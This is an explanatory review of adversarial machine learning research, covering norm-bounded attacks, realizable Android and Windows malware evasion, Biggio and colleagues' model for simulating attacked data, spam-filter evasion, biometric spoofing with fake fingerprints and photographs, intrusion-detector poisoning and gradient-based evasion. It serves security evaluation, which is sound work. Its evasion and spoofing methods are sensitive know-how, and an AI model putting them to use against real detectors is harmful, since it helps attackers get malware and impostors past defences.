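Shirian and colleagues also found that the search for an attack has to enforce the constraint as it runs. On CIFAR-10, one algorithm succeeded about 92% of the time when it kept its changes within 16/255 at every step, but only 3.8% of the time when they ran it without a cap and trimmed its changes to 16/255 afterwards. An evaluator who used the second method would have judged the classifier almost immune to small, spread-out changes.

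### Do norms describe real attackers?

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, argue that a small norm rarely matches what limits an attacker in practice. The researchers, most of them at Google, sorted attackers by what the input must preserve and looked for a realistic case of each:

| What the attacker may submit | Realistic case |
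|---|---|
| A given input with a change that nobody can detect | None found |
| A given input with any change that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match that has to get past a copyright detector |
| Anything that looks ordinary | A disguised face that has to get past cameras and guards |
| Anything that carries a payload | Spam or malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

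People who watch a pirated boxing match readily tolerate odd cropping, so the pirate has no reason to make his changes to the video subtle. Well over fifty papers on defences, however, had assumed an attacker who receives a random input and can add only a perturbation of small norm. Some of them gave the example of altering a stop sign to crash self-driving cars, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that an attacker could knock the sign over instead.

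Norms are also a poor measure of how similar pictures look to people. Shifting a picture by one pixel is hard to notice but usually produces a large change in every norm. Two pictures at the same ℓ2 distance from an original can also look very different from each other.

Gilmer and colleagues attacked what was then the best defended classifier of handwritten digits, which had held up against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. When they let the attacker change the background by any amount but not the digit itself, the classifier failed on every image, though a person could still read the digits. The attacker could also fool the classifier without knowing anything about it by drawing a line across the image at a random angle, which took a median of 6 attempts.

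They add that an attacker may not need to alter any inputs. Someone who can submit ordinary inputs until the classifier makes a mistake benefits from any increase in its error rate on those inputs, and many defences against small perturbations raise that rate. Ian Goodfellow, one of the authors, disagreed with his colleagues about how much weight to give this. He thought it also mattered whether an attacker could find errors easily and repeat them, and that designers should weight the error rates on ordinary inputs and under attack by how often they expect attacks. In one comparison, a defended classifier was the better choice only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

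These objections count most against budgets set by convention. Gilmer and colleagues exempt some earlier work on spam, which limited the number of changed features but gave a realistic reason for the limit. The Cagliari formula doesn't require a norm, so an evaluator could define Φ(D_c) as every image in which a person can still read the digit. This is hard to do in practice because there is no simple formula an algorithm can use to check whether an image belongs to that set. The evaluator should also let spammers who compose an image from scratch start from whichever message suits them best, since they are not altering a random example.

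### From feature vectors to working programs

A further problem with malware is that a change to the feature vector may correspond to no working program. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, distinguish the feature space of the classifier's vectors from the problem space of real objects such as apps. A feature mapping φ turns an app z into its vector x = φ(z). An attack in feature space finds a useful change δ, but the attacker then needs a real app z′ with φ(z′) = x + δ, which may not exist.

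An attacker may want to add one feature to an Android app, such as a call to a system function. The call needs valid parameters and may need supporting code, which adds other features. Pierazzi and colleagues call these side-effect features and write them as η, so the app the attacker builds has the vector x + δ + η. The extra features can make the app look more harmless or more malicious, and the attacker usually can't calculate in advance which.

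They ask evaluators to state four constraints for any attack on real objects:

- which transformations the attacker can carry out;
- which behaviour must survive them, and which tests confirm that it has;
- what would make the object look suspicious to a person;
- which automatic clean-up steps, such as deleting unused code, the attack must withstand.

They also prove that an attack on real objects can exist only if an attack exists in feature space under the constraints that real objects impose on features. A successful feature-space attack therefore doesn't establish that a harmful app can evade the classifier. If no feature-space attack is possible, no app can evade the classifier, but this holds only when the constraints allow everything a real attacker could do, which an arbitrary budget does not.

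For example, in their experiment on Android malware, they attacked Drebin and Sec-SVM, a hardened version that Biggio, Roli and others had developed. Sec-SVM spreads its weights more evenly, so an attacker has to change more features to evade it. The researchers copied pieces of code from harmless apps into malicious ones and placed them behind conditions that are never true when the app runs, though this is hard to tell from the code. They tried this on the malware each classifier had caught, 5,330 apps for Drebin and 4,108 for Sec-SVM.

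Every app that their software could process without an error evaded the classifier. Sec-SVM forced them to add more features, but one transplanted piece of code adds many at once, and most apps took less than 100 seconds to modify. Counting changed features had made Sec-SVM look safer than it was against this attacker. Feature-space tests can therefore count attacks that nobody can build and exclude large changes that take almost no effort.

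### Attacks that keep the program working

The Cagliari group's reply was to build real transformations into the attack. Demetrio, Biggio and Roli (2022), in *Practical Attacks on Machine Learning*, accept that adding numbers to an input makes no sense for programs and that a norm may have no practical meaning there. They write the problem as:

maximize L(h(x; δ), y; θ) over δ, subject to g(δ) ≤ ε

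L is the loss, which grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label y, and θ here stands for the classifier's parameters. The function h applies a real transformation to x, and δ now holds the settings of that transformation, such as the angle if h rotates an image. The function g measures size in whatever way suits the application. The evaluator has to choose an h that preserves what matters about the input, such as what a program does.

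Windows programs allow many such transformations because their file format has unused space. Each file begins with a header for the old DOS system. Windows needs only two short entries in this header, so an attacker can overwrite the rest. The attacker can also append bytes to the end of the file or insert new sections that the program never uses. *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) restricts attacks to such additions, so the evaluator doesn't have to run the malware after every step to check that it still works.

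Demetrio and colleagues measure the change to a file by the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of bytes that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one file into the other. With at most 4 kilobytes of inserted content, a gradient-based attack lowered the detection rates of several neural networks within 5 to 20 steps. Another attack copied content from harmless programs into new sections and evaded a decision-tree detector with 10 to 500 queries. This second attack also reduced the number of commercial scanners that recognized the Petya ransomware from 59 to 40.

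That second attack inserted 700 kilobytes on average, which the researchers describe as small. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) argues that malware generally loses little of its usefulness as the change grows, since the victim doesn't look at the file's contents. A budget in bytes is useful for increasing the attack strength step by step, but a malware author doesn't have to stay within it.

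The group has questioned whether the earlier attacks on real Android apps worked as well as reported. In *DroidBreaker*, Scano, Soi and colleagues (2026), including Biggio and Roli, examined the transplantation method of Pierazzi and colleagues. To add a single web address, the method inserted the entire class of code that contained it and a stand-in for Android's telephone functions. This extra code often prevented the modified app from being rebuilt. Pierazzi and colleagues left failed transplants out of their success rate and checked only that the finished apps installed and started, which is weak evidence that malware still works because it often runs in the background.

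Scano and colleagues make smaller changes and run a stricter test, comparing the logs and system calls of the original and modified apps. Their modified apps evaded four detectors at high rates and roughly halved detections by commercial scanners. The objection that feature-space attacks may be impossible to build is therefore correct in general, but it does not make Android detectors safe. Researchers still disagree about the older method. *More Is Never Less* (2026), published five months after *DroidBreaker*, cites the older method as a realizable attack that produced an evasive version of every malware sample.

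*More Is Never Less* deals with attackers who can only add features. A designer can defend against them without setting a budget by using a monotone classifier, in which adding features, however many, never makes an app look less malicious. A linear detector is monotone if none of its weights is negative. This constraint can make a detector less accurate. Pierazzi and colleagues cite a monotone detector for Windows malware that had many false positives and caught 13% less malware on average. The protection also depends on the attacker being unable to remove features. *DroidBreaker* hides an app's existing system calls, permissions and web addresses as well as adding new ones, so a guarantee against additions alone would not cover it.

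## Building attacked data sets, with three complete evaluations

The evaluator uses a model of the attacker to derive an attack strategy, such as misspelling or inserting up to 20 words in every spam email. To measure the damage, the evaluator needs training and test sets like those the classifier would receive under that attack. Biggio and colleagues describe such data with a probability model and give an algorithm that draws samples from it. They apply both to a spam filter, a fingerprint and face verification system, and a network intrusion detector.

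### A model of data under attack

Each sample has a feature vector X and a class Y, which is either legitimate (L) or malicious (M). Biggio and colleagues add a variable A, which is true (T) if the attacker has manipulated the sample and false (F) otherwise. They then split the joint distribution into three factors:

p(X, Y, A) = p(Y) p(A|Y) p(X|Y, A)

The factor p(Y) gives the class proportions, which an attacker can change, for example by sending more spam. p(A = T|Y) is the share of each class that the attacker manipulates, and p(X|Y, A) is the distribution of feature values in each class for manipulated and untouched samples. The evaluator specifies these factors separately for the training and test data, because many attacks affect only one of the two data sets.

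Samples that the attacker leaves alone follow the same distribution as the collected data D:

p(X|Y, A = F) = p_D(X|Y)

The stationarity assumption behind cross-validation therefore still holds for this part of the data. Each class as a whole is a mixture of manipulated and untouched samples:

p(X|Y) = p(X|Y, A = T) p(A = T|Y) + p(X|Y, A = F) p(A = F|Y)

Suppose an evaluator wants a test set of 1,000 emails in which 60% are spam and the spammer has disguised half of the spam. Then p(M) = 0.6, p(A = T|M) = 0.5 and p(A = T|L) = 0. On average the set contains 400 legitimate emails, 300 ordinary spam emails and 300 disguised ones. If the filter catches 95% of ordinary spam and 20% of disguised spam, it catches 0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × 20% = 57.5% of all spam. If the spammer had disguised all of the spam, so that p(A = T|M) = 1, it would catch only 20%. A detection rate under attack therefore means little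 unless the evaluator also states what share of the malicious samples the attacker manipulated.

The model can also cover several kinds of manipulation at once, with a separate variable (A₁, A₂, …) for each. An evaluator who expects legitimate mail to change over the years can let the distribution of untouched samples depend on time.

### Drawing the samples

For most attacks nobody can write down a formula for p(X|Y, A = T). The evaluator can instead simulate a number of attack samples and draw from them at random. The algorithm needs the desired number of samples n, the distributions p(Y) and p(A|Y), and either a formula or a set of examples for each combination of class and manipulation that occurs. It repeats these steps n times:

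1. Draw a class y from p(Y).
2. Draw a value a, true or false, from p(A|Y = y).
3. Draw a feature vector x from p(X|Y = y, A = a). If there is no formula, pick one at random from the set of examples for y and a, and leave it in the set so that it can come up again.
4. Add x to the new data set with the label y.

A disguised spam email keeps the label M, so it counts as an error if the filter lets it through.

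The evaluator runs the algorithm on each ordinary split of the collected data. If the attack affects only test data, the training sets stay as they are and the algorithm builds only the test sets.

Drawing more samples does not make the attack more varied. If the test split contains 240 spam emails and the simulation makes one disguised version of each, the 300 disguised emails in the example above include at most 240 different ones.

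In some poisoning attacks, each new sample depends on the training data gathered so far. For these, the algorithm first draws all the classes and values of A, then fills in the untouched samples, and finally generates the attack samples one at a time.

Biggio and colleagues expect the resulting error estimates to have about the same bias and variance as those from ordinary resampling. This expectation covers only sampling error. A larger data set or more repetitions won't correct errors caused by an unrealistic simulated attack.

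The three evaluations use these settings:

| | Spam filter | Fingerprint and face system | Intrusion detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data under attack | Test | Test | Training |
| Malicious share of the training data | As collected | As collected | Raised from 0 to 50% |
| Manipulated share of malicious training samples | 0 | 0 | All |
| Manipulated share of malicious test samples | All | All | 0 |
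| Source of the attack samples | Test spam with up to n_max words changed | Impostors with one matching score replaced by a genuine user's | Copies of the test intrusions |

The attacker manipulates no legitimate samples in any of them.

### Choosing among eight spam filters

The spammer in this evaluation knows every weight of a linear filter, which again passes any email with a score g(x) below zero. With a budget of n_max words, the best attack on an email x is the version x′ with the lowest score:

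minimize Σ wᵢxᵢ′ subject to Σ |xᵢ′ − xᵢ| ≤ n_max

The bias w₀ does not appear because no change of words affects it.

Inserting an absent word adds its weight wᵢ to the score, and misspelling a present word subtracts its weight. The spammer therefore gains by inserting words with negative weights and misspelling words with positive ones. Each such change lowers the score by |wᵢ|, whatever other changes the spammer makes, so the best attack uses the changes with the largest |wᵢ|. An evaluator can compute this attack by going through the words in decreasing order of |wᵢ|, making every change that lowers the score and stopping after n_max changes.

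For example, an email might have a score of 3.0 and contain two words with positive weights, 2 and 1.5, while the most useful absent word has a weight of −0.5. Misspelling the word with weight 2 lowers the score to 1.0, so the filter still blocks the email. Misspelling the other word as well lowers it to −0.5, and the email gets through. With a budget of three changes, the attacker also inserts the absent word, which lowers the score to −1.0.

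The third change makes no difference at a threshold of zero, but it would help against a filter with a lower threshold. This matters because Biggio and colleagues measure performance by AUC₁₀%, which covers a range of thresholds.

This shortcut works because the filter is linear and every change uses the same amount of the budget. In a nonlinear classifier, the effect of one change depends on the others, so the evaluator needs a search algorithm.

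Biggio and colleagues changed the feature vectors directly rather than rewriting the emails. This is less of a problem with emails than with malware, since anyone can insert or misspell a word. But the count of changes is approximate, because a feature records only whether a word occurs. Misspelling all five occurrences of a word, for example, counts as one change.

Biggio, Roli and colleagues used TREC 2007, a public collection of 25,220 legitimate and 50,199 spam emails. They took the first 20,000 emails in chronological order, trained on the first half and tested on the second, so the test emails were newer than the training emails. They split the emails into words using the method from SpamAssassin, a widely used spam filter, and ranked the words by how much information each gives about whether an email is spam. They then trained a linear SVM and a logistic regression classifier on each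 of four word sets, the top 1,000, 2,000, 10,000 and 20,000, which gave eight filters.

Without an attack, all eight filters performed very similarly, so a designer using an ordinary test would have no reason to prefer any of them. As n_max increased, their performance fell at very different rates, reaching zero for every filter between 30 and 50 changed words. An AUC₁₀% of zero means the filter catches no spam, even at a threshold where it blocks 10% of legitimate mail.

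Logistic regression with 20,000 words did best at every attack strength above zero. Biggio and colleagues conclude that the designer should choose it, since it is no less accurate than the alternatives when there is no attack.

This recommendation is based on a single split of one email collection. The experiment does not show that logistic regression is harder to evade in general, and a filter of that type did worse than naive Bayes in one of Lowd and Meek's tests. A larger vocabulary may help by letting the learning algorithm spread weight over more words, but the experiment did not test this explanation.

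### Faking one of two biometric traits

A multimodal biometric system checks more than one bodily trait. In this example, the user claims an identity and presents a finger and their face. One program, called a matcher, compares the fingerprint with the one stored for that identity, and another does the same for the face. Each matcher produces a score, which is higher for a closer match. A fusion rule then combines the two scores and accepts or rejects the user.

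Designers commonly believed that such a system was harder to fool because an impostor would have to fake both traits. Biggio and colleagues tested this belief for the likelihood ratio rule, which accepts a user if

p(x_fing, x_face|L) / p(x_fing, x_face|M) ≥ t

L stands for genuine users, M for impostors, and t for the threshold. Biggio and colleagues treat the two scores as independent within each class, so the ratio is the product of one ratio for the fingerprint and one for the face.

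Because the ratios are multiplied, one fake trait can be enough. Suppose the threshold t is 100 (all numbers here are invented). An impostor's own face gives a ratio of 0.05, because such a low score is 20 times as common among impostors as among genuine users. A perfect copy of the victim's fingerprint gives a ratio of 10,000. The product is 500, so the system accepts the impostor even though the face doesn't match.

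The simulated impostor knows whom to impersonate and which traits the system checks, but knows nothing about the fusion rule and gets no feedback. The impostor can fake only one trait, so Biggio and colleagues ran the evaluation once with a fake fingerprint and once with a fake face. To avoid making any fakes, they assumed that a fake scores exactly as well as the real trait, and simulated each attack by replacing the impostor's score for that trait with a genuine user's.

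The scores came from a public NIST data set of 517 people. For each matcher, it contains one genuine score and 516 impostor scores per person, which makes 517 genuine and 266,772 impostor samples. Biggio and colleagues used the scores from one of the two face matchers and the scores for the left index finger, with 80% of the samples for training and 20% for testing.

A designer who ignored attacks might choose a threshold at which the system accepts 90% of genuine users and 0.1% of impostors. At this threshold, an impostor with a perfect fake face has about a 10% chance of getting in, and one with a perfect fake fingerprint about 70%. The system still accepts 90% of genuine users, since the attack changes only the impostors' scores.

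### How good real fakes are

Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that assuming perfect fakes might be too pessimistic. Biggio, Fumera and colleagues had already tested this assumption against real spoofing attacks in *Security evaluation of biometric authentication systems under real spoofing attacks* (2012). They confirmed that an impostor can get in by faking one trait, but found that assuming perfect fakes can greatly exaggerate the danger. Akhtar's doctoral thesis at Cagliari, *Security of Multimodal Biometric Systems against Spoof Attacks* (2012), gives detailed figures for such tests.

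The researchers made fake fingerprints by having volunteers press their fingers into a soft mould, then filling it with silicone, latex, gelatin or alginate. They made fake faces by holding a printed photograph of the victim, or a laptop showing one, in front of the camera. Some photographs closely resembled the stored images. Others were personal pictures that the volunteers supplied, much like those an attacker might find on the web.

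No available data set contained real fakes of both traits from the same people, so Akhtar paired faces and fingerprints from different people at random and averaged the results over 25 runs. The table shows how often the likelihood ratio rule accepted an impostor at a threshold where it accepted 0.1% of impostors without fakes:

| Fake trait | Real fake | Simulated perfect fake |
|---|---|---|
| Latex fingerprint | 56.2% | 92.4% |
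| Silicone fingerprint | 10.0% | 94.0% |
| Photograph similar to the stored image, shown on a laptop | 0.14% | 0.17% |
| Personal photograph, shown on a laptop | 0.08% | 0.13% |

The perfect-fake assumption overstated the success of silicone fingerprints by a factor of more than nine. Even so, an impostor with a silicone finger had a 10% chance of getting in, a hundred times the intended rate. The claim that one fake trait can be enough to get in is therefore better supported than the 70% figure.

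Fake fingerprints scored worse than real ones because casting loses some fine ridge detail and adds flaws. A photograph similar to the stored image has no flaws that affect face matching, and its scores were very close to those of genuine users. The acceptance rates for fake faces in the table are low because the face matcher was much less accurate than the fingerprint matcher, so even a perfect fake face did little to outweigh a fingerprint that did not match.

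The choice of assumption also affects the design of defences. Akhtar tested a fusion rule that other researchers had built to resist perfect fakes. In the system with silicone fingerprints, at the same 0.1% setting, this rule wrongly rejected 8.3% of genuine users and accepted 9.6% of impostors with silicone fingers. The ordinary likelihood ratio rule wrongly rejected 4.6% and accepted 10.0%. The rejection rate varied widely between runs, but the rule built for perfect fakes made more errors on genuine users and gave little extra protection.

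The tests also partly support the old belief that combining traits improves security. Impostors who faked both the finger, using silicone, and the face, using a photograph similar to the stored image, had less success against the combined system than against either matcher alone. But the combined system was still far from secure. At the strictest threshold Akhtar considered, the attack raised the rate at which the likelihood ratio rule accepted impostors from 0.31% to 55%.

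### Simulating fakes of different quality

Making fakes is slow work, and an evaluator can't make every kind. Akhtar therefore proposed simulating fakes whose quality lies anywhere between useless and perfect:

s_F = (1 − α)s_I + αs_G

Here s_I is an impostor's score, s_G is a genuine user's score drawn at random, and α is the quality of the fake, from 0 to 1. With an impostor score of 0.2, a genuine score of 0.8 and α = 0.25, the fake scores 0.35. Setting α = 1 gives the perfect fake. The values of α that best matched the real fakes were 0.91 for photographs similar to the stored image and 0.05 for silicone fingerprints, although the match for fingerprints was rather poor.

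Akhtar then returned to the NIST scores with a related model that shifts the mean and spread of the impostors' scores towards those of genuine users. One system combined the face matcher from the 2014 evaluation with the right index finger, and its threshold accepted 1% of ordinary impostors. When the impostors' fingerprint scores moved 15% of the way towards the genuine ones, the system accepted more than half of the impostors, so a fake can be far from perfect and still defeat this rule. Fake faces raised the acceptance rate more slowly, because the face matcher's genuine and impostor scores overlapped more.

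Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*, let α vary from one attempt to the next, since fakes of the same kind do not all score equally well. They fitted its mean and spread to the known fakes and grouped the results into three scenarios for each trait:

| Impact | Fingerprint fakes | Mean α | Face fakes | Mean α |
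|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Alginate, an older set of silicone casts | 0.08 | Personal photographs, wearable masks | 0.38 |
| Medium | Gelatin | 0.23 | Printed photographs | 0.78 |
| High | Latex, a newer set of silicone casts | 0.40 | Photographs similar to the stored image | 0.91 |

In the data model, the variable A for each matcher now takes the value 0 for no fake and 1, 2 or 3 for the three levels of impact. Fakes of the same kind gave similar values of α across different sensors, matchers and groups of users. An evaluator can therefore simulate an attack with latex fingers, for example, on a new system without making any.

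To check the model, the researchers used two newer collections of fakes that had not been used to build it. They set the likelihood ratio rule to reject 2% of genuine users. The rule then accepted 37.8% of the fake fingerprints, close to the 41.8% in the simulated high-impact scenario. It accepted only 3.1% of the fake faces, compared with 51.8% in the simulation. The new face fakes were of lower quality than the high-impact scenario assumes, so an evaluator who relied on that scenario would have greatly overestimated the risk from fake faces.

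Biggio and colleagues also simulated the full range of fake quality, and the results for the real fakes almost always fell within the resulting bands. That range runs from fakes no better than the impostor's own trait to nearly perfect ones, so this agreement is weaker support than it may seem.

The simulated attack also influenced which fusion rule looked best. The researchers averaged the acceptance rates for ordinary impostors and impostors with fakes, weighting them equally. Under simulated high-impact attacks, a rule trained on such attacks had the lowest average, 14.0%, compared with 17.1% for multiplying the two scores. With the real fakes, multiplying the scores did best, at 7.1% compared with 9.3% for the trained rule. Results varied so much between runs that this reversal is only suggestive, but it shows why a designer should compare rules under more than one kind of attack.

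### Poisoning an intrusion detector

An anomaly-based intrusion detector learns what normal network traffic looks like and raises an alarm when traffic differs from that. Because normal traffic changes, the detector needs regular retraining on recent traffic, most of which nobody has checked by hand. An attacker can add packets to this traffic so that the detector learns to treat a later intrusion as normal.

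The detector in this evaluation counts how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in a packet and ignores their order. An attacker can therefore easily make a harmless packet with exactly the same features as an intrusion by shuffling the intrusion's bytes. Because the shuffled packet is harmless, a tool that screens the training traffic for known intrusions is unlikely to remove it.

Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the features and the general type of classifier, but not the training data or the parameters. The classifier is a one-class SVM, which learns from examples of normal traffic only. It judges a packet x by its similarity to training packets:

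k(x, xᵢ) = exp(−γ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

The parameter γ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. At a squared distance of 10, the similarity is 0.90 for γ = 0.01 but only 0.007 for γ = 0.5. The designer in this example has to choose between these two values.

The data consisted of 1,699,822 normal packets that a web server had received over five days in 2006, and 205 packets from known intrusions. Biggio and colleagues trained the detector on the first 20,000 normal packets of day one and tested it on the first 20,000 of day two and all 205 intrusion packets. They then added attack packets to the training set, stopping when these made up half of it because they considered an attacker unlikely to control most of the traffic.

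Without poisoning, γ = 0.5 performed slightly better than γ = 0.01. Once about 1% of the training packets came from the attacker, it performed worse, and its performance kept falling steeply as the attacker's share grew. With γ = 0.01, performance hardly changed until the attacker's share exceeded 30%, and then declined only slightly. Biggio and colleagues recommend γ = 0.01 unless the designer thinks an attacker could not realistically inject more than 1%.

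With γ = 0.5, the detector fits its training data too closely. Each training packet makes the small region around it look normal, so an attack packet makes the matching intrusion look normal too. With γ = 0.01, every packet's score depends on thousands of training packets, so a few attack packets among them have little influence.

The attack samples in this experiment have the same feature vectors as the intrusions in the test set. This is reasonable for an attacker who poisons the training data to get particular intrusions through, but the experiment does not show whether the poisoning would also help different intrusions. Unlike optimized poisoning attacks, the attack here does not search for the training packets that would do the most damage.

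All the attack samples come from the same 205 intrusions. At a 1% share, the training set contains about 202 attack packets, which would include about 129 different intrusions on average because the algorithm draws with replacement. At 50%, it contains 20,000 attack packets, so each intrusion appears about 98 times. Beyond the first few per cent, a stronger attack mostly adds copies of the same packets. A real attacker with more varied intrusions might get different results.

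The good result for γ = 0.01 also depends on the performance measure. Biggio and colleagues set another SVM parameter, ν, to 0.01, so the trained detector rejects at most 1% of its training packets. If 20% of these packets come from the attacker, the detector must accept at least 95% of the attack packets, whatever the value of γ. It would then also accept about 95% of the test intrusions, which have the same features.

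AUC₁₀% does not reveal this problem because it ignores the threshold the SVM learns. A high value shows only that intrusions still look less normal than most legitimate traffic. To benefit from that, the designer would have to set a new threshold using traffic known to be free of attack packets.

### What the evaluator still has to supply

Biggio and colleagues point out that their results, like those of any empirical evaluation, depend on the data. Another email collection could change how fast the eight filters fail, and perhaps which does best. The alternative is to derive a classifier's security mathematically, but this requires a complete model of the task and the attacker's behaviour, which is very difficult to develop for most real applications.

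Biggio, Roli and colleagues also acknowledge that a procedure meant for every kind of classifier can give only general guidance on simulating attacks. For example, the evaluator has to state how far an impostor can raise a fingerprint score, but researchers learned this for silicone and latex by making casts and testing them.

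## Computing the strongest evasion attack

An attacker can find the best attack on a linear spam filter by sorting the words by weight, but this shortcut doesn't work against a nonlinear classifier. Biggio and Roli recall that in the early 2010s, people increasingly thought nonlinear classifiers might therefore be harder to evade.

### A robustness claim based on a weak attack

Šrndić and Laskov (2013), in *Detection of Malicious PDF Files Based on Hierarchical Document Structure*, built a detector whose features are paths through a PDF file's structure, such as /OpenAction/JS, which leads to a script that runs when someone opens the document. They assumed that an attacker could add paths but not remove any, since removal might break the malicious code.

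For their strongest attack, Šrndić and Laskov picked the legitimate file that the classifier was most confident about and copied all its features into each of 5,000 malicious test samples. This cut the detection rate of a linear SVM to about 50%. An SVM with a radial basis function (RBF) kernel, the similarity measure that the intrusion detector also used, missed 28 of the malicious files before the attack and 30 afterwards. They reported a success rate of 0.025%, although two more files in 5,000 is 0.04%. They had no mathematical explanation for the RBF SVM's resistance, but suggested that its nonlinear transformation was hard for an attacker to invert.

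The experiment did not support that conclusion. Copying one file's features is an attack suited to a linear classifier, where each added feature raises or lowers the score by a fixed amount. An RBF SVM scores a file by its distances from the training files, and a malicious file that keeps all its own features may stay far from every legitimate file. Biggio and Roli point out that resistance to an attack designed for another kind of classifier is weak evidence of resistance to the worst case.

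### Following the gradient

The reply came within the year, and Šrndić and Laskov were among its authors. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, wrote the attack on a malicious sample x⁰ as an optimization problem:

minimize g(x) subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

The classifier labels x legitimate if the discriminant function g(x) is below zero. An attacker who does not know g uses the function ĝ of a surrogate classifier.

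Nobody has to invert the classifier to solve this problem, because a small step against the gradient ∇g(x) lowers the score. In a linear classifier the gradient is the weight vector w everywhere. For an RBF SVM it is

∇g(x) = −2γ Σ αᵢyᵢ k(x, xᵢ)(x − xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is +1 for malicious training samples and −1 for legitimate ones, and αᵢ is the weight that the learning algorithm gave to sample i. A step against this gradient moves x away from malicious samples and towards legitimate ones, and nearby samples usually have the most influence. The attack recomputes the gradient after every step:

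```
x ← x⁰
repeat
    x_old ← x
    v ← gradient of g at x, divided by its length
    x ← x − t·v                      (t is the step size)
    if x is outside the allowed set:
        x ← nearest allowed point
until |g(x) − g(x_old)| < a small constant
return x
```

The published pseudocode omits the absolute value from the stopping test, so the search as written would end after the first step that lowers the score.

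As an invented example, suppose a classifier has two features and the function g(x) = x₁x₂ − 8. A malicious sample at (4, 3) scores 4. The gradient there is (x₂, x₁) = (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8). A step of size 1 against v leads to (3.4, 2.2), where the score is 7.48 − 8 = −0.52, and the sample evades detection. If the budget is only 0.8 in ℓ2 distance, the algorithm moves the point back to (3.52, 2.36), where the score is 0.31. Further steps along the edge of the allowed region lower the score only to about 0.30, so no attack within this budget succeeds.

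When features take only whole-number values, as word counts do, the attacker can move to the neighbouring allowed point closest to the descent direction, as long as the score falls. The method also needs a gradient, which decision trees do not have. An evaluator can attack a tree through a differentiable surrogate or use a different search method.

### Pulling the attack towards legitimate samples

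Gradient descent finds a local minimum, which may not be the lowest point the budget allows. The search can also move into regions with hardly any training data. Training barely constrains g there, so the score may level off above zero, and a surrogate's score may be a poor estimate of the target classifier's.

Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards closeness to known legitimate samples:

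F(x) = ĝ(x) − (λ/n) Σ k((x − xᵢ)/h)

The sum runs over the n legitimate samples that the attacker has. Dividing it by n gives a kernel density estimate, which is high where legitimate samples are common. The bandwidth h sets how far each sample's influence reaches, and λ sets the weight of the term. The attack follows the gradient of F instead of g.

This term can supply a direction where g is flat, and it steers the search to regions where a surrogate is more likely to agree with the real classifier. It also makes the path to evasion less direct, so the attacker may need more changes. With λ = 0, the algorithm minimizes only the score.

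### Digits and PDF files

An experiment on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, shows the effect of the term. Biggio and colleagues trained a linear SVM on 100 images to tell 3s from 7s, then altered a 3 in steps that each changed the total brightness by 10 units. After 500 steps the total change was 5,000 units, an average of about 6 per pixel on a scale of 0 to 255. With λ = 0, the classifier soon classified the image as a 7, although it only weakly resembled one. With λ = 10, the score fell more slowly, and the final image looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7.

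For the main experiment, the researchers used 500 malicious and 500 legitimate PDF files, which they split at random into equal training and test sets five times. The features were counts of about 100 keywords. PDF's versioning mechanism lets an attacker append new objects without changing the old ones, so the simulated attacker could only add keywords, up to 50 per file. The researchers set each classifier to block 0.5% of legitimate files and measured how much malware it missed.

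The linear SVM missed almost all of the PDF malware after 5 to 10 keyword additions. In most cases the attack kept adding the keyword /Linearized until its count reached the cap of 100 or the budget ran out. The attack also evaded RBF SVMs, though it needed more additions. With some settings, the density term made it much more successful against them.

The neural networks looked far more robust before the researchers added the density term. Their outputs pass through a sigmoid function, which keeps the output g between 0 and 1 and multiplies the gradient by g(1 − g). This factor is 0.25 at an output of 0.5 but only 0.001 at 0.999, so for most malicious files the search stopped after a few steps. With the density term weighted at λ = 500, the search could continue, and evasion became much more common. The networks had seemed robust because the search failed, and evaluators have to check for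 this problem in any test.

Biggio and colleagues repeated the attacks with surrogate classifiers trained on only 100 samples, which the target classifier had labelled. These attacks were only slightly less successful than those with perfect knowledge. But the conditions favoured the attacker, since the surrogates used the same features and type of algorithm as the target, and their samples came from the same collection of files.

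*Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018), a survey of PDF attacks, credits these results as the first to show that nonlinear malware detectors can be vulnerable at test time. The results refute the general claim that nonlinearity protects a classifier. They do not measure how well the optimized attack would have worked against the original detector, which used structural paths instead of keyword counts and learned from far more files. According to Biggio and Roli, Šrndić and Laskov later used the gradient attack and found that PDF detectors with nonlinear algorithms were vulnerable after all.

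### Attacking a robot's vision system

With more than two classes, the algorithm moves up the gradient of the error-generic or error-specific objective. In the earlier detergent example, an error-generic attack first pushes the sample towards hair spray, the wrong class with the highest score. If another wrong class then scores higher than hair spray, the attack switches to that class.

In *Is Deep Learning Safe for Robot Vision?* (2017), Melis, Demontis and colleagues applied this method to the iCub robot. The robot's vision system passes each picture through a deep network that other researchers had trained on ImageNet photographs. It takes 4,096 numbers, called deep features, from a late layer and gives them to a simpler classifier that can learn new objects quickly. To attack the whole system, Melis and colleagues used the chain rule, multiplying the classifier's gradient with respect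 to the deep features by the gradient of those features with respect to the pixels.

They tested three classifiers on 100 pictures of each object: a linear SVM, an RBF SVM and an RBF SVM that could reject pictures. The two that could not reject pictures lost accuracy at a similar rate as the ℓ2 budget grew. They also simulated a printed sticker, without making a physical one, by altering only the pixels of the detergent's label. The attack still succeeded, though the change was easier to see.

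The rejection defence relies on an RBF SVM's scores falling with distance from the training data. The system accepts the highest-scoring class only if its score is positive. Otherwise it treats the picture as a possible attack or an unknown object, and the robot can ask a person for the label. In most tests this classifier lost accuracy more slowly than the others. Stricter thresholds improved its security further but rejected more unaltered pictures.

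The defence works against pictures whose deep features lie in empty regions, which Melis and colleagues call blind spots. With a larger budget, the attack moves a picture's deep features among those of another object, where no classifier using the same features can tell the two objects apart. To see why the features were so easy to move, the team changed pictures by an ℓ2 distance of 10 in pixel space. Random changes of that size moved the deep features by 0.022 on average, while adversarial changes moved them by 2.386, more than a hundred times as far. Melis and colleagues conclude that a designer has to retrain the network itself to remove this weakness.

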